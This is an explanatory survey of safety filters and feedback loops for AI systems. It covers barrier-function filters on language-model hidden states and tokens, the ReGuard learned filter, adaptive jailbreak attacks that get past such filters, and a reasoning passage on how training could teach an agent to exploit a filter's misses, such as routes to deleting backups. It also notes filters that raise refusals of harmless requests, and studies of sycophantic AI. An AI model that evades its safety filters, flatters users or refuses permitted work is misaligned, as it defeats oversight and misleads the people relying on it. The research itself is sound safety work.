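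The comparison with a conventional controller suggests when a supervisor might be worth having. Without the gate, Rosenthal's agent had a 95th-percentile error of 59 when the column started far from its specification, compared with 162 for the conventional controller. When the column started on specification and only had to withstand disturbances, the agent's error was about ten times the controller's, at 3.90 against 0.38. The agent's advantage in the first task also depends on the language model. With a different model, Nemotron-3-Super, only 33 of 800 runs of that task finished.

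A supervisor that can only change settings cannot correct every fault. *OperAItor* (2026) describes a simulated acetone plant with a language-model agent above eight conventional control loops. In four scenarios where a condenser lost its cooling, none of the single supervisory actions evaluated could keep the run from failing. The plant has 11 safety functions that work independently of the agent, so the agent is not its last protection.

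Harm can also build up through a series of decisions that are each acceptable on their own. In one of Rosenthal's scenarios, the feed to the column rose by 20% and the purities drifted. Without the gate, the language model accepted the drifted values as its new targets in 6 of 10 runs. In one run, the lighter liquid's share of the bottom product was heading toward 69% instead of 1%.

The gate still passed the early steps of this drift, because each proposal led to a stable 30-minute forecast within all nine limits. It began to block proposals only when the forecast reached the 3% limit for the bottom product. The gate cut the 95th-percentile error from 11.5 to 0.77, but it couldn't bring the column back to the specification. The last accepted targets had already drifted, and when the model finally proposed returning to the specification, the gate rejected the move because the simulation predicted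 an impossible negative flow.

Rosenthal found that adding one line to the prompt, telling the model to keep to the specification, reduced drifting runs from six in ten to none. That fix relies on the model following its instructions, and the gate was supposed to make that reliance unnecessary. To stop the drift without relying on the model, the gate would have to limit how far the targets can move from the specification over many decisions, which would also restrict the large target changes for which the supervisor was most useful.

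## Safety filters that correct an agent's actions

Rosenthal's gate checked only the next 30 minutes, so it could pass an action that caused trouble later. A *safety filter* is meant to cover all later times. It lets any controller propose an action, checks whether there would still be a safe way to continue after that action, and substitutes another if not. The controller can be a language model that nobody can analyse, because the proof concerns only the filter and the system it protects.

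### The barrier condition

Let h be a barrier function, which is non-negative exactly on the safe set. One way to keep h from falling below zero is to limit how fast it may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −αh, for some fixed α above 0.

The condition allows h to fall quickly far from the boundary, where h is large, but h must not fall at the boundary. It implies that h(t) is at least h(0)e^(−αt), which never reaches zero.

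Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at speed v, and h is its distance from the wall in metres. Then dh/dt = −v, so the condition becomes v ≤ αh. With α at 0.5 per second, the speed limit is 5 metres per second at a distance of 10 metres and 1 metre per second at 2 metres. If the controller keeps commanding 3 metres per second, the filter does nothing until the robot is 6 metres away. From then on it slows the robot so that the remaining distance halves every 1.4 seconds. A larger α lets the robot keep its speed for longer but requires harder braking.

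If a proposed action breaks the condition, the filter replaces it with the closest action that meets the condition, as the shield for the robot arm did. Such an action has to exist, so Du and Chan define a *control barrier function* as an h for which every state in the safe set has at least one available action that meets the condition.

A barrier function works only if some allowed action satisfies its condition at every state it counts as safe. In the worked example, x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) with u between −1 and 1, suppose every state between −10 and 10 is acceptable. For a loop that moves in steps, the condition is h(next state) ≥ (1 − α)h(current state). Take h = 10 − |x| and α = 0.5. At x = 8 the next state may be at most 9, which a push of −0.6 achieves. At x = 9 the next state may be at most 9.5, but even the full push of −1 leads to 9.8. The filter has let the state pass 5, beyond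 which the motor can't bring it back. With h = 5 − |x|, some push satisfies the condition at every state between −5 and 5. Engineers can check this over a whole region by bound propagation, as Li and colleagues note, but first they have to find a suitable h.

### A simple controller in reserve

The *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, pairs a complex controller that has no safety proof with a simple one that engineers have already analysed and proved safe. The safe region is a set of states within which the simple controller can keep the system. The complex controller runs the system while the state stays in this region. If its next action would take the state outside, a switch hands control to the simple controller.

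In the worked example, the simple controller is u = −0.5x, clipped to the motor's limits. If the state starts between −4.9 and 4.9, this controller keeps it in that interval. If the state is 4 and the complex controller proposes a push of 0.5, the next state would be 5.3, so the switch rejects the proposal and the simple controller moves the state to 3.8. At every step, either the accepted action or the simple controller keeps the state in the interval, whatever the complex controller proposes.

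The switch is too cautious when the simple controller is weak. If the simple controller used only half the motor's force, it could hold states only up to 2.5 in either direction. The switch would then block states between 2.5 and 5, although the motor could bring the system back from them.

### Finding the states that are already lost

*Reachability analysis* computes the largest set of states from which the system can still be kept safe. It works backwards from the unacceptable states. A state is lost if every available action leads to an unacceptable state or to another lost one. In the worked example, with a limit of 10, states above 9.17 are lost because even the full push leaves the system above 10. States above 8.47 are also lost because the full push leaves it above 9.17. Repeating the calculation lowers the threshold to 7.89, then 7.41, and it approaches 5, the edge of the region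 of attraction.

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, describe the same idea with a value function. Let ℓ be the distance to failure, which is negative after a failure. The value of a state is the lowest ℓ that the system will meet if it does its best to avoid failure:

V(state) = the maximum, over all policies, of the minimum of ℓ over all later times.

The safe states are those where V is at least zero. The filter accepts the agent's proposed action if V would still be at least zero afterwards, and otherwise substitutes the action that gives the highest V. It therefore intervenes only when necessary to keep the system safe. Computing V on a grid is impractical for larger systems, so engineers approximate it with a trained network, but the safety proof no longer holds for the approximation.

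### A learned filter for language-model agents

Pandya and colleagues trained a filter of this kind, ReGuard, for agents that receive their observations as text. A small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, reads a description of the situation and scores the possible actions. The filter builds its own internal representation from the text and doesn't use the protected agent's activations, so it can protect different agents.

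The training signal is the distance to failure that a simulator reports after each action. For a filter that only has to avoid failure, training moves the score of each action towards

(1 − γ)ℓ + γ · min(ℓ, best score available from the next state),

where ℓ is measured after the action and γ is 0.99. The minimum carries the warning of a later failure back to the actions that made it unavoidable. With γ at 1, the update would not be a contraction, and standard training methods could fail to converge.

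The main test uses a simulated car that moves at a constant speed past two round obstacles. It can steer left or right or go straight, but it can't brake. The table shows how often the car reached the goal safely when each controller made every decision. The remaining runs ended in neither success nor failure.

| Controller | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning controller given the exact state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
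| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on a language model's verdicts about single actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

Pandya and colleagues then used ReGuard as a filter over three open models and compared it with Llama Guard, a classifier that blocks unsafe output, which they had retrained to predict whether the next action would cause a collision. The retrained classifier produced the fewest failures, but only because it stopped the simulation before each predicted collision, which a real car at full speed can't do. The agents reached the goal no more often with the classifier than without it. Adding a recovery controller that had succeeded in 81.9% of runs when driving alone made little difference. The classifier looked only one step ahead, and by the time it reacted, it was often too late to avoid a collision.

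ReGuard had the highest success rate of these filters, but its monitor wrongly approved 44% of the actions from which its own recovery policy went on to fail. It correctly approved 99% of those from which the policy could keep the car safe. Pandya and colleagues claim no formal guarantee.

The evidence from the other two tasks is more limited. In a simulated shop, the filter had five clicks to bring a cart under a $50 budget. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight carts, and ReGuard's base model with five. In the last task, ReGuard gave written advice to a simulated driver, played by another language model. ReGuard's prompt contained the correct steering choice, so the task tested its ability to persuade. ReGuard intervened on 62% of steps and raised the driver's success rate from 44.9% to 64.2%. A driver who followed only urgent-sounding advice still failed in 57% of runs.

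### Steering hidden states

A filter can also act inside the model. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) presents BarrierSteer, a method that changes a language model's *hidden state* (the list of numbers that one of its layers computes at each token) but not its weights.

They began with responses labelled safe or unsafe, and recorded the hidden state at every token. Every token of an unsafe response counts as an unsafe example, even if the response starts harmlessly. A small network b learns to be positive on safe hidden states and negative on unsafe ones. If b is negative while the model is writing, BarrierSteer takes the change in hidden state since the previous token and replaces it with the closest change u that satisfies

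∇b · u + αb ≥ 0.

This is the barrier condition, because ∇b · u is approximately the change in b. The method can combine several barriers into one smooth function that is never higher than the lowest of them. Tran and colleagues trained separate barriers for 14 kinds of harm. A single barrier lowered the rate of harmful responses from 22.8% to 4.7% on average, and all 14 together lowered it to 0.9%.

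The main test of BarrierSteer used 80 harmful behaviours that were absent from the training data. Nine known attack methods supplied prompts for both training and testing. A tenth, adaptive attack was not used in training and optimised its prompts against the defended model. The table gives each rate without and with BarrierSteer.

| Model | Known attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
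|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.5% → 0.0% | 70% → 53% | 28.0% → 32.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 20% | 20.4% → 21.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 2% | 41.6% → 43.4% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 25% | 27.6% → 29.4% |

BarrierSteer did better against known attacks than all six other defences that Tran and colleagues tried, including safety reminders in the prompt, retraining and steering in a fixed direction. SaP, the most similar method, uses linear boundaries and let through 5–24% of known attacks and 63–76% of adaptive ones. It also took at least 140 milliseconds for each corrected token, compared with 2.4 for BarrierSteer. On Gemma, however, deleting one fixed direction from the hidden state let through 32% of adaptive attacks, compared with 53% for BarrierSteer, but it reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 74% to 50%.

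Qwen2's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 24.9% to 13.0% with BarrierSteer, although Tran and colleagues say the method preserves the model's abilities. Accuracy fell by almost the same amount with three other steering methods and with BarrierSteer at its weakest setting, so the cause may be something these tests share.

The paper's theorem can't explain the good results either. It proves that, under a simplified model of one step, any violation shrinks at a rate of at least α. With α at 0.01, as in the table, the guaranteed rate is 1% per token, so a violation could take 69 tokens to halve. The simplified model also doesn't predict the new hidden state that the network computes for the next token after each correction.

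### Barrier proofs for text generation

*CBF-LLM* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2024) applies the filter to a language model's choice of the next token, using Llama 3 and a RoBERTa model. *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2025) continues this approach. The barrier condition limits how far each token can lower a classifier's score for the text. For example, if the text so far scores 0.8, scores below zero are unacceptable, and α is 0.5, the filter rejects any token that would lower the score below 0.4, even if the text would still be acceptable.

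Silvestre, Abella and Tabuada (2025), in *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, instead treat the model's layers as moments in time. The vectors that represent the prompt's tokens change from layer to layer, and the last vector determines the next word. The filter can move only one vector, that of an extra token in front of the prompt. The barrier is

h = γ − (toxicity score of the last vector),

where γ is the highest score allowed. The first vector affects the last through the attention mechanism, so moving it changes how fast h is changing but not h directly, just as a brake changes a car's speed before its position. Silvestre and colleagues therefore use the condition twice. They define h₁ = dh/dt + αh and require dh₁/dt ≥ −α₁h₁. This keeps h₁ from going below zero, which in turn gives dh/dt ≥ −αh.

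One paper proves that, for almost every choice of attention weights, a suitable movement of the first vector exists. The proof assumes that the score is smooth, that its slope is nonzero near the edge of the safe set, that the layers form a continuous process, and that the filter can move the vector as strongly as needed. The paper includes no training or experiments and does not design the controller.

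Under this condition, h can still come arbitrarily close to zero. In *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) add a function that grows without bound as h falls towards a chosen margin. They prove that h then stays above the margin, and test the filter on a transformer with two tokens and a single attention head. Each token is a point on a circle, and the toxicity score depends on its angle from a direction declared safe. They set this score by hand, so the test involved no training either.

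In 150 runs with the new filter, the median closest approach to the toxicity threshold was 0.34, compared with 0.08 for the filter of Silvestre and colleagues, but the new filter used 56 times as much control effort. About 1.3% of the runs broke the margin of 0.1, although the theorem rules this out. Singh and colleagues think this probably happened because the theorem assumes continuous correction, whereas the simulation corrects in steps. When they added an adversarial disturbance of size 0.1, 18% of the new filter's runs crossed the toxicity threshold itself, compared with 55% for the earlier filter.

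### Does a safe score mean a safe world?

These theorems prove that a learned or chosen quantity stays above zero. This rules out harm only if the quantity is negative in every harmful state.

The theorem of Silvestre and colleagues holds for almost any smooth score, even one that rated recipes as toxic and threats as harmless, so it does not guarantee that the text itself is harmless. They nevertheless write that their change to the model ensures that the output never becomes toxic. A survey, *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026), similarly describes token filtering as ensuring that text respects safety constraints such as toxicity thresholds. In both cases, the guarantee covers only a classifier's score. Singh and colleagues more carefully limit their guarantees to their mathematical model and its score, excluding deployed language models.

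They also show how the two claims could be connected. Suppose the filter uses a smooth copy of a classifier, and the two scores never differ by more than η. If the filter keeps the copy's score more than η below the threshold, the original's score is below the threshold too. The same argument would work for harm itself if someone could measure harm on the same scale and bound its difference from the score in every situation. Tests alone can't establish that bound, just as they can't bound the error of a learned model.

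In Tran and colleagues' tests on Gemma, none of the known attacks succeeded, but more than half of the adaptive attacks did, against the same model and the same kind of filter. An adaptive attack searches for prompts that still produce harmful text despite the filter. The results also depend on the automated classifier used to identify harmful responses, since any harmful response it missed would count as safe.

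ReGuard's training signal is closer to harm because it measures collisions and money instead of judging text. The filter can still mispredict outcomes, as its 44% rate of wrongly approved actions shows, and the simulator can differ from the real world. The tests so far cover chat models with up to 9 billion parameters, a toy car, eight shopping carts and a two-token transformer. They don't show how such a filter would perform on an agent that uses real tools for weeks of work.

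### Failures that the filter causes

A filter may have no safe action left to choose. In Singh and colleagues' model, the first token loses its influence wherever the score's slope is zero, and the required correction grows without limit near such a point. Their algorithm then reports that the certificate is unavailable, but a working system would still need a fallback. For language-model agents, the usual fallback is to refuse or stop, which can itself cause damage, for example if an agent halts halfway through moving a company's database.

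A filter can also keep a system safe by stopping it from completing its task. Suppose a robot heads straight for a goal behind a pillar. The permitted action closest to the one it chose is always to approach more slowly, so the robot slows to a stop in front of the pillar and never goes around it. Pandya and colleagues avoid this in the driving tasks by training the recovery policy to reach the goal as well as avoid collisions.

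With language models, safety filters lead to more refusals and wrong answers. When Tran and colleagues raised α on Qwen2 from 0.01 to 1, the success rate of adaptive attacks fell from 25% to 3%. But the model also refused 77% of harmless requests, up from 29%, and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 56% to 38%.

Further training of the agent can undermine a learned filter. The experiments with ReGuard and BarrierSteer kept the protected model's weights fixed. If developers instead train an agent with the filter running and reward it only for finishing tasks, the training does little to discourage dangerous proposals, because the filter corrects them without reducing the agent's reward. The agent will then be more dangerous if the filter fails.

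Training can also teach an agent to exploit the filter's mistakes. Suppose deleting backups saves time, and the filter blocks 99 of the 100 ways an agent might do it. Training reinforces the one that gets through, so a filter that missed 1% of the agent's attempts before training could miss nearly 100% of them afterwards. Penalising the agent each time the filter intervenes would discourage the dangerous proposals it catches, but training would still favour those it misses.

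The switch in the worked example doesn't have this weakness, because its proof covers every possible proposal. A learned filter is supported only by test results, so developers would have to repeat the tests on the trained agent's proposals. If the filter reads hidden states, they might also have to retrain the barrier, since training the model changes what those states mean.

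## People who respond to the system, and retraining on their responses

Developers regularly retrain most predictive models on fresh data. If people have reacted to the previous version, the new data partly reflect that version's influence. For example, a video service promotes the videos it expects people to watch longest, and the promotion increases how long people watch them. A forecast of light traffic on a road can attract enough drivers to jam it. The model and the people form a feedback loop in which each round of retraining is one step.

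### Retraining as a loop

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) sets out the theory of such loops. It describes people's reactions with a *distribution map* D, where D(θ) is the distribution of the data that appear once a model with parameters θ is in use. In *repeated risk minimisation*, an idealised form of retraining, the developer finds the parameters with the lowest average loss on the current D(θ), deploys the new model and repeats. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data it has influenced returns the same model.

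Suppose the video service predicts a single number, the average minutes that people will watch a video. They would watch for 10 minutes if the prediction had no effect, and each predicted minute adds e minutes by making the video more prominent. With squared error as the loss, the best prediction for any data is their mean, so

next prediction = 10 + e × last prediction.

With e at 0.5 and a first prediction of 0, the next four predictions are 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75, and they converge to 20. With e at 1.1, the next three are 10, 21 and 33.1, and the tenth is 159. This second loop also has an equilibrium, at −100 minutes, but it is unstable.

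For models with many parameters, the convergence theorem uses three constants:

- **Sensitivity, ε.** When the parameters change by one unit, the data move by at most ε on average. If loan applicants adjust each of their details by 0.2 times the weight that the model gives it, ε is 0.2.
- **Strong convexity, γ.** The slope of the loss rises by at least γ for each unit that the parameters move, so the loss has a single, well-defined minimum.
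- **Smoothness, β.** The slope of the loss changes by at most β when a data point moves by one unit.

If the parameters change by one unit, the data move by at most ε, and the slope of the average loss changes by at most εβ. The minimum then moves by at most εβ/γ. Retraining is therefore a contraction if the ratio ρ = εβ/γ is below 1, or equivalently if the sensitivity ε is below γ/β. It then converges to a single stable model from any starting point. In the video example, γ and β are equal, so ρ is e.

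Convergence slows as ρ approaches 1. At ρ = 0.99, the distance to the stable model takes 69 rounds to halve, or almost six years with monthly retraining. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) reports that the same sensitivity determines whether a model can give valid uncertainty ranges for its predictions.

Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the assumptions is dropped. Without strong convexity, it can fail even when the model has only a tiny influence on the data. For example, if the loss is linear in the parameter, the best parameter is always at one end of its allowed range, and a slight shift in the data can move it to the other end in every round.

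### Stable models need not be good ones

A bank may charge applicants more interest if its model predicts a higher risk of default, and the extra interest can itself cause defaults. Suppose that 5% of a group would default at the lowest interest rate, and that each percentage point of predicted risk raises the actual default rate by half a point. Retraining converges to a prediction of 10%, and 10% of the group then default. The model is stable and exactly right, but the extra interest caused half of the defaults.

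The bank's data would not reveal this. In their survey *Performative Prediction* (2023), Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data that a stable model produces never contradict it. Anyone can test for stability by retraining once, but current data don't show how people would have behaved under a different model.

A stable model may also not have the lowest error. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin, and we can adapt their example to loans. A model predicts that a fraction 0.5 + θ of group A and 0.5 − θ of group B will repay. The predictions are partly self-fulfilling, so the fractions that actually repay are 0.7 + 0.2θ in group A and 0.3 − 0.2θ in group B.

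| Model | Predicted repayment, A and B | Actual repayment, A and B | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable (θ = 0.25) | 75% and 25% | 75% and 25% | 0.1875 |
| Lowest error (θ = 0.33) | 83% and 17% | 77% and 23% | 0.1833 |

The second model is wrong about both groups but has a lower error, because its exaggerated predictions make people's behaviour easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this *steering*, as opposed to learning. Here steering leaves group B with a lower repayment rate than the stable model does, so a lower error isn't necessarily better for the people concerned either.

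Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable model and the one with the lowest error are close if the loss is strongly convex, the sensitivity is low and the loss doesn't change too steeply with the data. Without such conditions, the two models can be far apart. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites worst-case examples in which the stable solution has the highest error of all.

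### When the influence is strong

With e at 1.1, the predicted watch time grows without limit in the equation, but the length of a real video caps it. If the video lasts 60 minutes, the predictions rise to 60 and stay there, and people watch all 60 minutes, as predicted. In practice, a strong influence may therefore drive the loop to an extreme instead of making it diverge.

In the 1950s, the economists Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that a published forecast can come true even if people react to it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate the argument with a graph of the outcome against the forecast, both between 0 and 1. If the outcome changes continuously with the forecast, the curve must meet the diagonal at some point, where the outcome equals the forecast. This is Brouwer's theorem in one dimension, and again it shows only that such a point exists, not that the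 loop converges.

Finding a stable model with many parameters can be very hard even when one is certain to exist. *PPAD* is a class of search problems that always have a solution, but no known method solves all of them quickly. Each amounts to finding another end of a path in an enormous network, given one end. The other end must exist, but following the path may take exponentially many steps. A problem is *PPAD-hard* if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class. The best-known example is finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in a game where no player gains by being the only one to change strategy.

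*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding an approximately stable model is PPAD-hard once ρ can be slightly above 1. With a tolerance of 0.001 in the paper's measure of stability, hard cases occur with ρ no higher than 1.07. Like the video example, these cases use only squared error and data that shift in proportion to the parameters. The video example is easy because it has only one parameter, whereas the hard cases have many, each confined to a range, and it is difficult to work out which of them end up at their limits.

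This is a worst-case result, so a particular loop with ρ above 1 may still be easy to solve. Developers can also lower ρ by penalizing large parameters, which increases γ. But Anagnostides and colleagues warn that a penalty strong enough to bring ρ below 1 may eliminate the meaningful stable models.

### A signal that the model does not influence

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that retraining can converge under a strong influence if part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model. For a video x, he assumes that

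average outcome = αf*(x) + βh(x),

where h is the model in use, f* is the *stable signal*, such as the quality of the video, and β is now the strength of the model's influence. The model may also change which videos people see, as long as none disappears from the data. If the developer adds a penalty δ times the square of the prediction to the loss, the next model is (αf* + βh)/(1 + δ). This converges whenever the absolute value of β is below 1 + δ.

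In the video example with e at 1.1, a penalty of 0.5 turns the rule into (10 + 1.1 × last prediction)/1.5, which converges to 25. But when the service predicts 25 minutes, people watch for 37.5, so the penalty stabilises the loop by making the prediction too low. Predictions for different videos still stay in proportion to their signals, so a video with a signal of 8 instead of 10 settles at 20 instead of 25. If a service needs only a ranking, it can instead rescale all its predictions together to a fixed size after each round. Hardt proves that the ranking then converges to that of the signal for any positive influence, from almost any starting point.

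Hardt illustrates the result with a click that depends 90% on the ranking and 10% on quality, and writes that retraining eventually settles on quality. That requires the ranking to influence clicks equally strongly for every item. Suppose one video has a signal of 10 and an influence of 0.5, and another has a signal of 8 and an influence of 0.8. Without a penalty, their scores settle at 20 and 40, so the video with the weaker signal ranks first. Hardt's formula for unequal influences allows for this. A penalty of 2 would restore the order, with scores of 4.0 and 3.6, but the service would have to know that it needs a penalty that strong. The stable signal is also whatever the model doesn't influence, which could be a misleading title as easily as quality.

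The same mathematics describes language models that learn partly from text written by their predecessors. If each new training set contains 10% fresh human text and 90% text from the latest model, the difference between the model's word probabilities and those of human writers shrinks by 10% per round, and halves in about seven rounds. If developers instead keep all earlier text and add new text in the same proportions, halving the difference eventually takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed. Both results assume unlimited data and perfect training, so they leave out the sampling errors that can accumulate in real models.

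### Thresholds and random mixtures

People often act on a prediction only if it crosses a threshold, and then there may be no stable model. In an invented example, a school tutors every pupil whose predicted risk of dropping out is at least 50%, tutoring always works, and every pupil without a tutor drops out. If the model predicts a risk of 100%, all the pupils get tutors and nobody drops out. The retrained model then predicts 0%, so nobody gets a tutor and everybody drops out. The predictions alternate between 100% and 0% forever as the model is retrained, and no predicted risk can match the resulting dropout rate. The example has the same structure as one by Perdomo and colleagues. Farina and Perdomo point to evidence of a real jump in outcomes at a threshold in Wisconsin's public schools, where pupils just below a cutoff in predicted graduation were much more likely to graduate than those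 above it.

Farina and Perdomo avoid the problem by choosing at random among several models. They call such a mixture stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data the mixture produces. They find one with a *no-regret algorithm*, which updates a model after each observation. As with Nakamura and colleagues' switching method, its average *regret* (its extra loss per round compared with the best fixed choice in hindsight) tends to zero, even if the data react to its choices. If the developer saves every model the algorithm produces and picks one at random for each prediction, the mixture's expected distance from stability is at most the average regret.

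The theorem requires a bounded loss and an algorithm with low regret, but makes no assumption about how people respond. Gradient descent, the standard way of training models, has low regret if the loss is convex. A neural network's loss isn't convex in the parameters, so there may be no stable mixture. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives a smooth, non-convex loss for which every mixture falls short of stability by at least a fixed amount.

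This kind of stability doesn't guarantee good outcomes, as the school example shows. If the school retrains on all past data instead of only the latest, starting from 100%, its predictions are 100%, 0%, 50%, 33%, 50%, 40%, 50% and so on. They approach 50%, and the mixture of these models becomes stable. But half of the models predict exactly 50%, which leads to tutoring, and the other half predict slightly less, which doesn't. A school that picks among them at random therefore loses half of its pupils. A school that always predicted 50% would have almost the same squared error and lose none.

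The algorithm also has to deploy a new model in every round. For a general convex loss, the guaranteed distance from stability falls with the square root of the number of rounds, so cutting it to a tenth requires a hundred times as many deployments. In their later paper, Farina and Perdomo reduce the number of deployments to roughly d · log(1/ε), where d is the number of parameters and ε is now the permitted distance from stability. Cutting that distance to a tenth then adds only a fixed number of deployments per parameter. They also prove that no method can do much better at high accuracy. But the number of deployments grows with the number of parameters, so the method suits small models that need high accuracy and would be impractical for a language model with billions of parameters.

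If ρ is at most 1, the developer can replace the mixture with a single stable model by averaging the parameters of the models this method returns. This works even at ρ = 1, where ordinary retraining can fail.

Real loops are harder than the basic theory assumes because people remember earlier models and several companies may retrain on the same people. With memory, the same model can produce different data the second time. For several companies, Farina and Perdomo describe an earlier theorem that requires the squares of the companies' values of ρ to sum to less than 1. Four companies with ρ at 0.6 would each converge alone, but their sum is 1.44, so the theorem doesn't cover them together. No-regret algorithms still work in both situations. With memory, though, the guarantee only compares the models used with a single alternative on the data that actually appeared, and leaves out how people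 would have developed under that alternative.

### Pilots who chase their own corrections

A feedback loop that includes a single person can become unstable within seconds. In a *pilot-induced oscillation*, a pilot tries to correct an aircraft's motion, the aircraft responds late, and each correction adds to the next swing.

In October 1977, the Space Shuttle prototype *Enterprise* began to pitch and roll repeatedly as Fred Haise landed it, because the flight-control system delayed his commands. The oscillation died away when he eased off the controls. NASA engineers later reproduced the problem by adding delays to the controls of an F-8 research aircraft, and they gave the Shuttle a filter that reduced the effect of rapid stick movements.

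In the 1960s, the American engineer Duane McRuer and colleagues had measured how pilots respond when they try to keep a displayed error at zero. Pilots adapt to the aircraft, for example by anticipating more when it is sluggish. As a result, the pilot and aircraft together behave in much the same way for many different aircraft, at least at the frequencies that matter most for stability. If x is the error, they approximately follow

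dx/dt = −c · x(t − τ),

where c is how strongly the pilot corrects and τ is the total delay. This is the equation that Goujon applied to software agents, and the error dies away only if cτ is below about 1.57. For a pilot with c at 4 per second and a delay of 0.3 seconds, cτ is 1.2. An extra delay of 0.1 seconds raises it to 1.6, and the swings grow.

The pilot's state of mind can also destabilise the loop. A pilot close to the runway may correct harder, and if c rises to 5.5, the original delay of 0.3 seconds is too long for the loop to stay stable. Large corrections can also add delay, because control surfaces have a maximum speed. In 1993, a Swedish Gripen fighter crashed during a display over Stockholm after rapid stick movements had driven its control surfaces to that limit. A loop that is stable for small corrections can therefore suddenly become unstable when the pilot makes a large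 one.

### Judgements that shift towards a biased AI

People who use an AI system repeatedly may change their judgement as well as their actions. Glickman and Sharot (2024) studied this in experiments with 1,401 participants, reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*.

In one experiment, people briefly saw a group of 12 faces and judged whether they were on average more sad or more happy. The correct answer was "more sad" half of the time, but the first participants answered "more sad" about 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers answered "more sad" about 65% of the time. A new group of people then did the task and saw the network's answer after giving their own. Their share of "more sad" answers rose from about 50% to about 56%.

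These figures allow a rough small-gain calculation. The network turned a bias of 3 percentage points into one of 15, a gain of 5. The new participants picked up 6 of those 15 points, a gain of 0.4. The product of the two gains is 2, so one trip around the loop doubled the bias. If both gains stayed the same, each round of retraining on new participants' answers would double it again, until the network gave the same answer almost every time.

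The experiment doesn't show that this would happen, because both gains are group averages at a single level of bias, and people might trust the network less as its errors became more obvious. It does show that the loop can amplify a bias even though people adopt less than half of what they see. Glickman and Sharot found that bias grew significantly more between people and AI than between people alone, partly because AI systems amplify bias and partly because of how people perceive them. Participants were often unaware of the influence, which makes them less likely to correct for it.

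Later work suggests that people may also reward the behaviour that influences them. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* describes a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues of AI systems that flatter or agree with users too readily. Such replies could make people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict with someone, but they also increased people's trust in the system and preference for it. If developers train the next version on users' ratings, this preference would favour more flattery. The study supports each half of that loop separately, but doesn't measure how much more flattering each new version would become.

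### Can a human response be a term in a proof?

The pilot equation comes closest. Engineers have measured both of its constants and can treat any behaviour it doesn't explain as a disturbance. But it applies to trained people giving their full attention to one displayed error. It is also an approximation fitted to experiments, so a proof would need a limit on how hard a frightened pilot might push the controls. Nobody has a comparable equation for a person who asks a language model for advice.

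For retraining, Hardt gives a way to measure people's response directly. In the video example with e at 1.1, the prediction rises by 11 in one round and by 12.1 in the next, a ratio of 1.1. Two rounds of retraining are enough to measure the model's influence, even if the loop is diverging. This works only if the response is proportional to the prediction and stays the same between rounds. If people's tastes change in the meantime, the ratio reflects both that change and the model's influence, and the developer can't separate them without further assumptions.

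The amount of measurement needed depends on whether the system treats people as a group or individually. Suppose e is 0.4 for nine users out of ten and 1.4 for the tenth, for an average of 0.5. A service that makes a single prediction for all of them converges to 20, because only the average response affects the mean. A service that retrains a separate model for each user has ten loops, and the tenth user's loop diverges. A personal assistant that adapts to its user is a loop of this second kind, so a proof of its stability would need a limit on each person's response.
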